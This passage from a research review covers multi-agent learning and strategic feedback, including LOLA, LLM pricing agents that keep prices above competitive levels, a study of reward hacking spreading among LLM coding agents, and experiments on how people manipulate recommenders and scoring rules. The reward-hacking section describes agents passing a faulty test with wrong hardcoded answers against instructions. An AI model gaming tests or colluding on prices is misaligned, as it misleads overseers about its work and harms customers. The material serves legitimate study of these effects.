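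$$\Delta\theta_1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V^1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V^1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V^2,$$

where $\delta$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. The term before the plus sign is the naive update. The term after it combines two things: which changes in the opponent would help agent 1, and how agent 1 can make the opponent learn them.

The two video sites with a supply of $1 + 0.2\theta_i + 0.1\theta_j$ illustrate the effect. When one site promotes cookery more, it attracts creators who also post on the rival site. This gives the rival a reason to promote cookery more too, which brings the first site more videos. With $\eta = 1$, two sites that both use LOLA settle at a weight of 2.04, slightly above the Nash equilibrium of 2 and closer to the best joint choice of 2.5.

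Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents either cooperate or defect. Each scores −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 0 and the other scores −3. Within a single round, an agent always scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. Over many rounds, an agent can do better with tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

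| Pair | Average score per round |
|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −1.99 each |
| LOLA agent against naive learner | −1.28 for LOLA, −1.54 for the naive learner |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 each |

Over 50 training runs, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat 81% of the time and naive learners 21% of the time. Tit-for-tat makes cooperation profitable for the opponent, so the opponent's next update makes it more likely to cooperate. An agent that looked even further ahead, by anticipating a LOLA opponent's update, scored −1.17 against LOLA, worse than a plain LOLA agent.

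LOLA has two drawbacks outside simple games. The first is that it needs the opponent's parameters, which a rival company would not reveal. In a harder test, two agents collected red and blue coins on a grid, and each lost two points when the other took a coin of its colour. LOLA agents chose coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read each other's parameters, but about 60% when they had to estimate them from behaviour. The second drawback is that LOLA assumes its opponent is naive. *COLA* (2022) points out that this is false when two LOLA agents meet, and calls such agents "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return.

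### Working out the other player during a game

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without giving agents each other's parameters or any assumption about how others learn. Their agents are small neural networks that read the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. They can change their behaviour as the history grows, even though their parameters stay fixed until the game ends, which is called in-context learning.

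In training, each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with random probabilities of cooperating. It had to work out from the moves which kind of opponent it faced. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. Agents ended up defecting if they were told at the start which kind of opponent they faced, or if they trained only against another learning agent.

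To find out why, Weis and colleagues trained agents in stages. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to recognise its opponent during the game and switch to a best response. They then froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation the other's best response while defecting often enough to take the larger share. Finally, they trained two extortionate agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within a game and later through training, which changed the other's parameters.

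The last stage was unreliable with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Some pairs of A2C agents cooperated for a while and then went back to defecting. Cooperation was more stable with Weis and colleagues' own method, a form of repeated retraining. Each agent has a model that predicts the next actions, observations and rewards. The agent uses this model to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours actions with higher predicted rewards. The resulting games become training data for the next model, a loop that Weis and colleagues connect to performative prediction. For stability, they keep the data from all earlier rounds of training, much as Khorsandi and colleagues do.

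They define a predictive equilibrium as a set of models in which each is the best predictor of the games the agents play when they use those models. In the theory's terms, this is a performatively stable equilibrium with prediction error as the loss. Under continuity assumptions, they prove that one exists if agents can draw their models at random. One also exists if each model only has to be at a point where its loss doesn't slope downward in any direction the model can move. The proofs don't show that training reaches such an equilibrium or that the agents cooperate at one.

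### Does training together absorb exo-feedback?

Gilbert and colleagues argued that training agents together turns exo-feedback into behavioural feedback. The prisoner's dilemma experiments support a weaker claim. In experiments by Foerster and colleagues and by Weis and colleagues, naive learners were exposed to each other's adaptation throughout training and still ended up defecting. Cooperation required either a learning rule that anticipates the other agent's update or a varied set of opponents that the agent had to tell apart.

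Weis and colleagues trained their successful agents only with similar learners and with fixed strategies based on the previous round, so the results don't show how those agents would treat a person or a rival's agent built differently.

Adaptability can also be a weakness. The extorted agent had fixed parameters but adjusted to its opponent during each game, much as a released language model responds to each conversation. In the A2C version, the new agent scored about 1.25 a round against it, whereas steady cooperation would have given each of them 1. Someone with enough practice against a released agent might learn to exploit it in the same way.

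### Q-learning and the price of a price cut

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma benefits every player, but when two shops cooperate by keeping their prices high, their customers pay more. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), the idea that pricing algorithms might do this by themselves emerged around 2015. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls it autonomous algorithmic collusion when learning algorithms reach prices above the competitive level without being designed to collude.

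In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors demonstrated this with Q-learning, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm. It keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$, each an estimate of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it updates the entry it has just used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

Here $r$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the new state, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In a market, the action is a price and the state can be the last prices that both firms charged. The table can then contain one reply to a rival's high price and another to a price cut.

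The simulated market has two firms with similar products that cost 1 to make. In a version scaled to 100 customers, firm $i$ sells

$$q_i = 100\,\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

units at a price of $p_i$. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, about 1.47. The monopoly price, which an owner of both firms would charge, is about 1.92.

| Prices | Profit of firm A | Profit of firm B |
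|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| A cuts to 1.66, B stays at 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

Firm A gains 7.5 from cutting its price for one period. If B then starts a price war that brings both firms' prices down to 1.47, A earns 11.4 less in each period of the war than it would at the high price. A firm that expects such a reaction does better by not cutting its price.

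*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes how the algorithms learned to keep prices high by punishing price cuts, with punishments that faded over several periods. *Institutional AI* (2026) adds that the algorithms did not need to communicate explicitly, but that the stability of the high prices depended on timing and on what each firm could observe.

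Critics doubted that firms would use such algorithms. Q-learning needs a long and costly training period before it prices well, and competitors can easily exploit it. A firm would have to accept poor prices during training and hope that its rival was doing the same.

### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need the long training period because they are already trained on large collections of text. Fish and colleagues put two agents based on GPT-4 into the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of prices, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit but didn't mention collusion, price wars or the kind of competitor it faced.

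Fish and colleagues ran each of the two versions of the instructions 21 times, and prices rose above the competitive level under both. One version repeated that the agent should protect profitability. The other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. The profitability version led to higher prices and to total profits close to those of a monopoly. A newer model they tested, GPT-5.2, also kept prices above the competitive level.

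To study the cause, they restarted the simulations at an early period and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which is good evidence that the written plans affected prices. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war, so the experiment may explain only part of the increase.

### How much depends on the set-up

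Two copies of the same model with the same instructions are unusually likely to collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when sellers differ, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to pursue long-run profit and "short-sighted" ones to pursue immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
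|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model tended to set a high price, and the smaller one followed it. Three agents charged more than two, but prices fell as more sellers were added. Fish and colleagues report that prices stayed high in their own tests with different pricing agents, so the effect of mixing agents seems to depend on which ones compete.

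*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a more competitive market, in which two firms sold the same product and the cheaper firm got every customer. Some agents set a price every period after reading the full history, including the rival's prices. Others read only a summary of their own results and set probabilities for a range of prices every 25 or 50 periods. Customers received 15% of the total benefit from trade when two agents with the full history competed, and 95% when two agents with summaries did.

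The researchers then changed one feature at a time in the market that Calvano and co-authors had used. They scored the results from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price. The score stayed near 1 when agents gave probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history roughly halved it, and all the changes together cut it to 0.13. Each test had only five runs, and the results varied widely in the tests that changed the agents' information.

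The agents' notes also changed. When agents saw the full history and the rival's prices, 96–99% of their notes discussed how to deal with the rival, compared with 3–6% when they saw summaries and the rival's prices were hidden. In these tests, leaving the rival out of the specification made agents less likely to plan around its response, which benefited customers. Bichler and colleagues warn that hiding prices doesn't always help. In one mixed market, an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices still learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable.

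These experiments also complicate the objection about training time. Many standard algorithms reached competitive prices, but those that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods. Over 2,000 periods, language models with summaries earned 71–72% of the combined profit against four standard algorithms, mostly by undercutting them. Fast adaptation can therefore push prices down when the competitor is slow. But an algorithm that used the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned made 71% of the combined profit against a language model with the full history.

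It is unclear how the number of firms affects prices. Keppo and colleagues found a much smaller price increase with four sellers than with three, and almost none with five. But Bichler and colleagues found that, in the market for identical products, four agents with full histories held the highest permitted price, while three repeatedly undercut each other and raised prices again. They ran each of these markets only once, so chance may explain the difference.

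### Cheating that spreads through a team

Pricing agents influence each other only through the market, but agents that work in a team can also read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads in this way. Its 17 preregistered experiments covered six leading models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round.

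Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. In most of the team experiments, an automatic check accepted any program that passed the visible tests, and a shared record showed each agent its teammates' programs and whether the check had accepted them.

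Of agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw a record of only honest work. This difference may overstate the effect of seeing a cheat, because the records came from teammates working on the same problem, and honest records may have been more common for problems that tempted few agents to cheat. Vaid also planted records, which gives a cleaner comparison.

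| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model, so the ranking may depend on the task.

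To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. No program was labelled, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. On another problem, no agent besides the planted one cheated in 3,055 submissions, so a cheating neighbour wasn't always enough to make others cheat.

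### Imitation or strategic response?

An agent might cheat because the check rewards cheating, which would be a strategic response, or because it has seen a teammate cheat. Vaid's experiments with gpt-5.6-luna partly separate these explanations.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 4 of 68 |
| An empty record and a sentence explaining that the check accepts code that passes the visible tests | 30 of 68 |
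| A teammate's cheat, with no label and no such sentence | 54 of 84 |
| A teammate's cheat labelled accepted, with the sentence | 81 of 84 |

The agents that saw only the explanatory sentence had no cheat to copy, so their behaviour looks like a strategic response to the check. The agents that saw an unlabelled cheat had no information about whether it had succeeded, so imitation explains their behaviour better. The rows come from different experiments, so the exact differences are less reliable than the pattern.

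How agents reacted to rejected cheats also suggests imitation. In one experiment, an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalized. The line reduced cheating from 96% to 68%, but an agent that cared only about the outcome should have stopped cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

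Every cheating agent in the first experiment wrote its own code, so imitation there didn't involve copying code. The record may simply have shown agents a method that works. When single agents saw a working cheat with no named author, 12 of 60 cheated, compared with 4 of 60 when they saw no cheat. Naming an accepted teammate as the author made no difference. In another experiment, all 84 agents copied a cheat attributed to a teammate, while 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it was presented as their own earlier attempt. The evidence that having a teammate matters in itself is therefore mixed.

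All the agents had fixed parameters, so the change came from what they read and remembered. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid leaves open whether the effect would last if a company repeatedly retrained its models on the accepted work, which the check would have helped to corrupt.

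Honest teammates could slow the spread of cheating if they warned the others early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents used the cheat when it had no label, but 82% used it when the check had already accepted it. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

### Causes and sizes

Simulations are good for establishing causes because a researcher can restart a market in its seventh period with one sentence changed, or show the same cheat to another group of agents under a different label. Researchers could also record a complete distribution map by releasing many versions of a model to the same simulated population. Other researchers can repeat the experiment, which is partly why Keppo and colleagues chose an open model over a commercial one they couldn't inspect.

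The size of an effect is much harder to carry over to the real world. Similar language models left customers with 15% or 95% of the benefit from trade, depending on how the researchers connected the models to the market. In one of Vaid's comparisons, agents copied cheats in 48 of 84 cases when other agents had written them, but in only 11 of 84 when the experimenters had. There is no typical deployment that would show which figure to use.

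Real incidents are also harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of agents that appears to have spread undesired behaviour through a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that read it may have been unusually easy to influence. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, the researcher chose which agents saw a planted cheat.

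A simulation is also limited by what its designers specify. The pricing experiments contain no customers who organise a boycott, no new competitors and no managers who overrule the algorithm. Researchers can add any of these once they think of them, but the simulation will not show exo-feedback through a channel that nobody has foreseen. Keppo and colleagues note that little public data exists on pricing by language models because firms have only recently begun using them this way, so the closest field evidence comes from older software, such as the programs that set petrol prices.

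## Experiments with people

People come to a system with their own ideas about how it works, whereas simulated agents have only the information their designers give them. Experimenters can randomly vary people's ideas while keeping the system the same, or show a rule to some people and hide it from others. This lets them test two assumptions behind most of the theory, that people respond to the model actually in use and that they respond in ways that benefit themselves.

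### Listeners who try to train a recommender

Music services usually treat a "like" as a sign that the listener enjoyed the song. But a listener may also "like" a song to get more by the same band, or ignore one they enjoy to avoid hearing too many similar songs. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do this, using a music player they had built.

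In their model, a service recommends an item $Z_t$ at each step $t$, and the user responds with some behaviour $B_t$, such as listening for 50 seconds and clicking "like". A naive user does whatever gives the most immediate enjoyment, $U(Z_t,B_t)$. A strategic user chooses a way of responding that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(Z_t,B_t)\right],$$

where later recommendations depend on earlier behaviour in whatever way the user believes they do. If researchers change that belief, or the number of steps $T$ that the user cares about, a strategic user should behave differently and a naive one should not.

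Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people online and analysed 657 of them, after excluding people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Each participant had two five-minute sessions in which they could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. At the start, the researchers told a random half that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, each participant received one of three messages at random. One message said that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another that it would give more weight to listening time, and the third gave no information about the algorithm. The player picked all the songs at random, so participants' actions did not affect which songs came next.

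People who read that the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who read that it tracked listening time. The ratio is about 1.8, although the paper's abstract gives 1.9. People given no information fell roughly halfway between. The promise of recommendations led to 3.6 more likes and dislikes, 3.0 more skips within the first five seconds of a song, and 6.9 more clicks on other controls. These participants seem to have sifted quickly through the songs to give the algorithm more data.

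The evidence on listening time is weaker. The message about listening time didn't clearly change how long people listened on average. Their listening times varied somewhat more between songs, which would happen if people stayed longer with songs they wanted more of, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The main threat to the result is experimenter demand, where participants do what they think the researchers want. Someone who reads that likes matter may click "like" just to be helpful. Cen and colleagues respond that behaviour also changed in ways the instructions never mentioned. The message about listening time didn't mention likes, yet people who read it used fewer of them. The promise of recommendations didn't mention any of the controls. Each participant also saw only one description of the study, so it was hard to guess what the researchers were comparing. The promise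 led frequent users of music services to give 4.7 extra likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 for occasional users, as we would expect if people who care more about recommendations work harder to improve them.

These arguments make it unlikely that demand explains the whole pattern, but they apply better to some results than to others. Telling people that an algorithm will pay attention to likes is close to asking them to use likes. If they used likes to get better recommendations, the message should also have had a larger effect on people who expected to receive recommendations. It didn't, which Cen and colleagues call surprising. They suggest that participants assumed from their experience with services such as Spotify that likes were the best way to influence recommendations, whatever the message said. The effect of the promise is therefore stronger evidence of strategic behaviour than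 the better-known comparison between the two messages.

In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described trying to influence algorithms on the platforms they normally used. This figure is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and its results varied widely. One person gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated to hear similar bands. Another clicked "like" on things they disliked so that YouTube couldn't pigeonhole them, and several used private browsing to keep some of their interests out of their profile.

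Some of these users want to help the algorithm and others want to mislead it, and a company can't easily tell from their clicks which are which. Cen and colleagues give the example of a platform that tests a new algorithm and sees more likes. The platform might conclude that users prefer the new recommendations, when users actually like them less and are clicking more to correct them.

### An app that paid people for how they used their phones

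Lenders in Kenya use data from people's phones to decide who can have a small loan. When Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran the experiment reported in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Some borrowers had already learned to exploit the system. According to a news story the paper cites, one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm and took $30,000 in a day.

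Financial regulations prevented the researchers from offering loans, so their app paid people according to a characteristic it inferred, such as their income or intelligence. In Nairobi, 1,557 adults installed the app, which recorded more than 1,000 indicators of phone use, including calls, texts and battery levels. Every Wednesday, participants could accept a new offer and saw its details only after accepting.

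The app made three kinds of offer. In control weeks, the payment didn't depend on how people used their phones. In other weeks, the app paid for a single behaviour chosen at random, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call (a shilling was worth about one US cent). In the last weeks, it offered up to 1,000 shillings if it classified the participant as, for example, a high earner. The researchers randomly varied which characteristic the app rewarded, whether it used a standard rule or one designed to account for manipulation, and whether participants could see the rule. Those who could see it also got a calculator that showed how changes in their behaviour would affect their pay.

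### Estimating the cost of manipulation

The payment rule is $\pi(x) = \alpha + \beta^{\top}x$, where $x$ lists a person's behaviours, $\beta$ is the payment for one more of each, and $\alpha$ is a fixed amount. Let $\bar{x}_i$ be what person $i$ would do without any incentive. Moving away from it costs

$$\tfrac12\,(x-\bar{x}_i)^{\top}C_i\,(x-\bar{x}_i),$$

so each extra text or call is more of a nuisance than the last. The matrix $C_i$ describes how hard it is for this person to change each behaviour. The best response is

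$$x_i^*(\beta) = \bar{x}_i + C_i^{-1}\beta.$$

The control weeks show what people normally do, and the weeks with a payment for one behaviour show how far they move from it. Because the payments were random, the researchers could attribute any difference between them to the payment. They estimated a cost of 0.035 for outgoing texts and 0.48 for outgoing calls, in cents per action squared. A payment of one cent per text should therefore get a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week ($1/0.035$), while one cent per call should lead to only about two more calls. Incoming messages were slightly harder to change than outgoing ones, and complicated measures, such as how much a person's texting varied from day to day, were much harder.

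The researchers also estimated how much people differ in their ability to change their behaviour. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier to change. When the researchers included differences that no survey question captured, people at the 90th percentile of this ability found it twice as easy as people at the 10th.

Such differences matter because a shift that is the same for everyone need not make predictions less accurate. Suppose the app predicts income from the number of calls a person makes. In suitable units, a person's calls and income are ordinarily equal, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The rule pays $\beta$ per call, and everyone responds by making $\beta$ more calls. With $\beta = 1$, the app can subtract one from every prediction and stay perfectly accurate, although everyone has made a pointless extra call.

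Now suppose that half of the people make no extra calls and the other half make $2\beta$ extra. Subtracting the average shift leaves predictions that are too high for one half and too low for the other. The calculation is the same as for the employer who expected applicants to prepare for a test. The best weight is again about 0.59, so the rule still uses calls but relies on them less.

The strategy-robust estimator makes this adjustment for many behaviours at once. If $y_i$ is the payment that person $i$ should ideally get, it chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimise the average of

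$$\big[y_i - \alpha - \beta^{\top}(\bar{x}_i + C_i^{-1}\beta)\big]^2.$$

A standard estimator leaves out the term $C_i^{-1}\beta$. Björkegren and colleagues compared their estimator with LASSO, a common method that fits a weighted sum and drops weak predictors. They limited both methods to three behaviours so that participants could understand the rules. The methods produced these payments for looking like a high earner.

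| Behaviour | Cost of changing it | Standard payment (cents) | Robust payment (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing call | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Outgoing text | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Incoming text | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Text sent or received from 6 to 10 pm | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule pays almost as much as the standard rule for calls, which are harder to manipulate, but cuts the penalty for outgoing texts by about three quarters. By the model's estimates, the standard rule would lead a typical person to send 11 fewer texts a week, and the robust rule would lead them to send three fewer.

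The estimator minimises the payer's error and gives no weight to the effort people waste. In the 2020 version of their study, Björkegren and colleagues describe an optional term for this effort. A government that cared about the burden on applicants might include it, though a firm interested only in accurate predictions would have no reason to.

### What disclosure cost

The next table shows each method's typical error in dollars per person per week, averaged over eight characteristics. This error is the square root of the average squared difference between what the app paid and what it should have paid.

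| | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, with no incentive | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Hidden rule | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Disclosed rule, as the model predicted | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Disclosed rule, as observed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. Disclosing the rule and also switching to the robust method would raise the error to $4.13, which is 9.3% higher than with the hidden standard rule and about 11% higher than with the hidden robust rule. The 2020 version gave increases of 23% and 8%, based on three characteristics. The 2025 figures use more than five times as many observations.

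The robust rule lost less because it gave people smaller rewards for the behaviours that were easiest to change, and because it allowed for the expected changes. When both rules were public, the robust rule's error was 11% lower across all characteristics, which is statistically significant. For income alone it was 5% lower, which could easily be due to chance. The standard errors are 5.9 percentage points for the 23% and 4.2 for the 9.3%, so the true loss from disclosing the robust rule could plausibly be from about 1% to 18%.

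Neither rule was very accurate to begin with. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, and even in control weeks the typical error was about as large as the average payment. A lender with a more accurate model could lose more from manipulation, so the 23% figure is a poor guide to what other organisations would lose.

Some people took part both when the researchers estimated the costs and when they tested the rules, which could make the robust method look better than it would with new participants. Björkegren and colleagues found similar results when they excluded anyone who had earlier been paid for a behaviour in the rule being tested. They also chose characteristics partly because the two methods produced different rules for them, and they acknowledge in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) that these characteristics may be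 unusually sensitive to manipulation. This choice probably exaggerates how much a typical organisation would gain from the robust method.

The appendix also reports mistakes made during the experiment. For example, the researchers used a slightly wrong distribution of people's ability to manipulate in most of the final weeks. They calculated that the median robust rule they used still achieved 90% of the improvement the corrected version would have brought, so these mistakes are unlikely to explain the result.

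### How well the model predicted people

The model predicted a 9.8% performance loss from disclosing the robust rule, close to the observed 9.3%. But it also predicted that disclosure would more than double the standard rule's error, which actually rose by 23%. The model was right about which rule would do better but greatly overestimated how much people would exploit the standard rule.

Some of the model's simplifications could contribute to such errors. It assumes that changing one behaviour doesn't affect the cost of changing another, because the data were too noisy to estimate most of these effects. But people paid for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. The model also assumes that people respond as strongly to deductions as to rewards, but participants seemed to respond less to deductions.

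When the rule was hidden, many people changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. Participants who tried to look like high earners without seeing the rule made about five fewer calls on average and sent 12 more texts, although the rule paid for calls and penalised texts. Those who saw the rule made 14 more calls and sent 17 fewer texts. None of these changes is statistically significant alone, but the same pattern appeared across all the characteristics. With hidden rules, 61% of the estimated changes went against what the app rewarded, while about 75% went in the rewarded direction once the rules were disclosed.

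When rules were hidden, assuming that people don't change their behaviour predicted the rules' errors better than the model of manipulation did, but the model did better for disclosed rules. A company that keeps its rule secret but assumes that everyone will find the best response to it could therefore correct for manipulation that doesn't happen. However, the rule may leak, or people may work it out over time. To imitate this longer process, the researchers held focus groups on the most effective ways to change each behaviour and discussed such methods with participants when they joined.

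Running an experiment like this is expensive, so Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, including 13 experts, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for different behaviours. The respondents generally overestimated how much people would change. The correlation between the costs implied by their guesses and the measured costs was only 0.30, although the 2020 version had reported 0.75 for an earlier analysis. In simulations for income, a rule based on the guesses still achieved about four fifths of the improvement of a rule based on measured costs, but for intelligence the guesses didn't help.

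### Job applicants who expect an AI

Participants in Kenya earned more if the app classified them favourably. Job applicants have a similar incentive, but they rarely see the scoring rule, so they have to guess what the assessor wants. In twelve studies with 13,342 participants, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse examined how people present themselves when they believe that an AI, rather than a person, will assess them. The University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) summarises the results.

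People who expected an AI to assess them emphasised analytical, systematic thinking and played down their intuition, creativity and emotional intelligence. Emanuel de Bellis and his colleagues attribute this to a common belief that AI favours analytical people, which affects behaviour whether or not it is true of the system being used.

The researchers included real job applications as well as controlled experiments, and found the same direction of change in all of them. The real applications matter because people in an online experiment have little to lose and may describe themselves differently when a job is at stake. The university's summary gives no effect sizes, so it is evidence for the direction of the change but not its size.

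The effect on an employer depends on whether all applicants change to the same degree. If everyone exaggerated their analytical side equally, the ranking would stay the same, just as a uniform increase in calls did not harm the app's predictions. But applicants differ in what they believe about AI and in how willing they are to act on those beliefs. Someone applying for a job as a counsellor might hide the empathy that the employer is looking for and lose to a less suitable candidate who gave no thought to the AI. The university warns that employers could end up with less variety in personality and ways of thinking.

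Retraining could also make the problem worse. If an employer later trained a model on successful applications, the data would include traits that applicants had displayed because they thought an AI would favour them. The model might then learn to favour those traits, making the applicants' mistaken belief true. This would be a self-fulfilling form of exo-feedback, though the studies do not show that it has happened.

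### Measuring the power to steer

A platform can also change what people do without their having any theory about it, simply by changing what they see first. Performative power is a measure of this influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe it as an answer to the question of how much a platform can steer its participants through its predictions. Formally, it is

$$P = \sup_{f \in F}\; \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(z(u),\,z_f(u)\big)\big].$$

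Here $U$ is the set of participants and $F$ is the set of changes that the platform could make. The behaviour of participant $u$ is $z(u)$ now and would be $z_f(u)$ after change $f$, and $d$ measures the distance between the two. The formula averages this distance over all participants and takes the largest average that any available change could produce.

Suppose each person who searches for running shoes has a 40% chance of clicking on a shop's link when it comes first, and a 25% chance when it comes second. If the search engine can only swap the top two links, and we measure only clicks on this shop, the search engine's performative power is 0.15. If it could also move the shop to the second page, where 2% of people would click on it, its performative power would be 0.38. An experiment that tries only some of the possible changes therefore gives a lower bound on performative power.

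Ordinary click records can't establish even that bound. Suppose the second link belongs to another shop and gets clicks from 15% of people, 25 percentage points less than the first shop. Part of that gap is due to position and part to relevance, because the search engine puts the link it ranks as most relevant at the top, and some people would click on the first shop wherever it appeared. Researchers have to randomize the order of the links to find out how much is due to position, which in this example is 15 points.

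In 2024, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt ran a browser experiment to measure how much the arrangement of search results affects what people click. Researchers working in the browser can change what a person sees without the search company's cooperation, so they can study a platform's influence even if the company would prefer they didn't.

Clicks on a rearranged page measure only users' immediate reaction. If a search engine changed its ranking permanently, the shops would respond too. In the example, moving from second place to first brings a shop 15 more visitors per 100 searches, so the shop should be willing to spend up to the value of those visitors to get there. It could spend the money on improving its service or on filling its pages with whatever the ranking algorithm rewards. A platform with more power over clicks therefore gives the businesses that depend on it a stronger reason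 to adapt, which links performative power to the incentives in the loan example.

Searchers' behaviour might also change over time. If people click on the top link because they trust the search engine to put good results there, a company that often promoted worse results could lose some of that trust. Its long-run power over clicks would then be smaller than the power measured by briefly rearranging the results. The measure can include such effects if $z_f(u)$ stands for behaviour after everyone has adjusted, but an experiment would have to last long enough to observe them.

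### Beliefs, mistakes and the missing loop

A distribution map assigns one set of data to each deployed model. In the music experiment, the same random selection of songs produced very different numbers of likes, depending on a message of one or two sentences. The data therefore depended on what people believed about the algorithm as well as on the algorithm. A company could change its data by publishing a help page or announcing an AI system it hasn't yet installed. An engineer who compared data from before and after a new release might then mistake the effect of the announcement for an effect of the model.

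Mistaken beliefs are also hard to include in a theory of best responses. A designer who knows people's incentives and how hard it is for them to change their behaviour can work out what they should do, but the participants in Kenya who couldn't see the rule often did the opposite. To predict their behaviour, the designer would have needed to know how they imagined a high earner uses a phone. Disclosing the rule made responses easier to predict, which supports Lucas's view that people's reactions to a rule are easier to forecast when they understand it, but it also made manipulation more effective.

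It is less clear how long mistakes last. People on real platforms learn from what happens after they click, but Cen and colleagues gave participants their beliefs in writing and observed each person for two five-minute sessions. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest experiments in which people form their own beliefs through repeated use. People in such an experiment might abandon some mistaken strategies and discover better ones that they were never told about.

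Neither the music experiment nor the one in Kenya followed a full loop in which people respond, the system retrains on their behaviour and people respond again. Cen and colleagues deliberately avoided a loop because they could not have separated the effect of the messages from the effect of hearing different music if the songs had depended on earlier clicks. Björkegren and colleagues fitted their rules before the final weeks and then tested them without retraining on the manipulated data.

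The retraining results come only from simulations based on the measured costs. When the standard method was refitted repeatedly, it came close to the robust method after about four rounds but then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the retrained rule eventually performed worse than the original. The simulated people responded according to the fitted cost model, which had overestimated how much real participants would exploit the standard rule, so retraining on real people might go better or worse.

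## Field data: what happened around deployed systems

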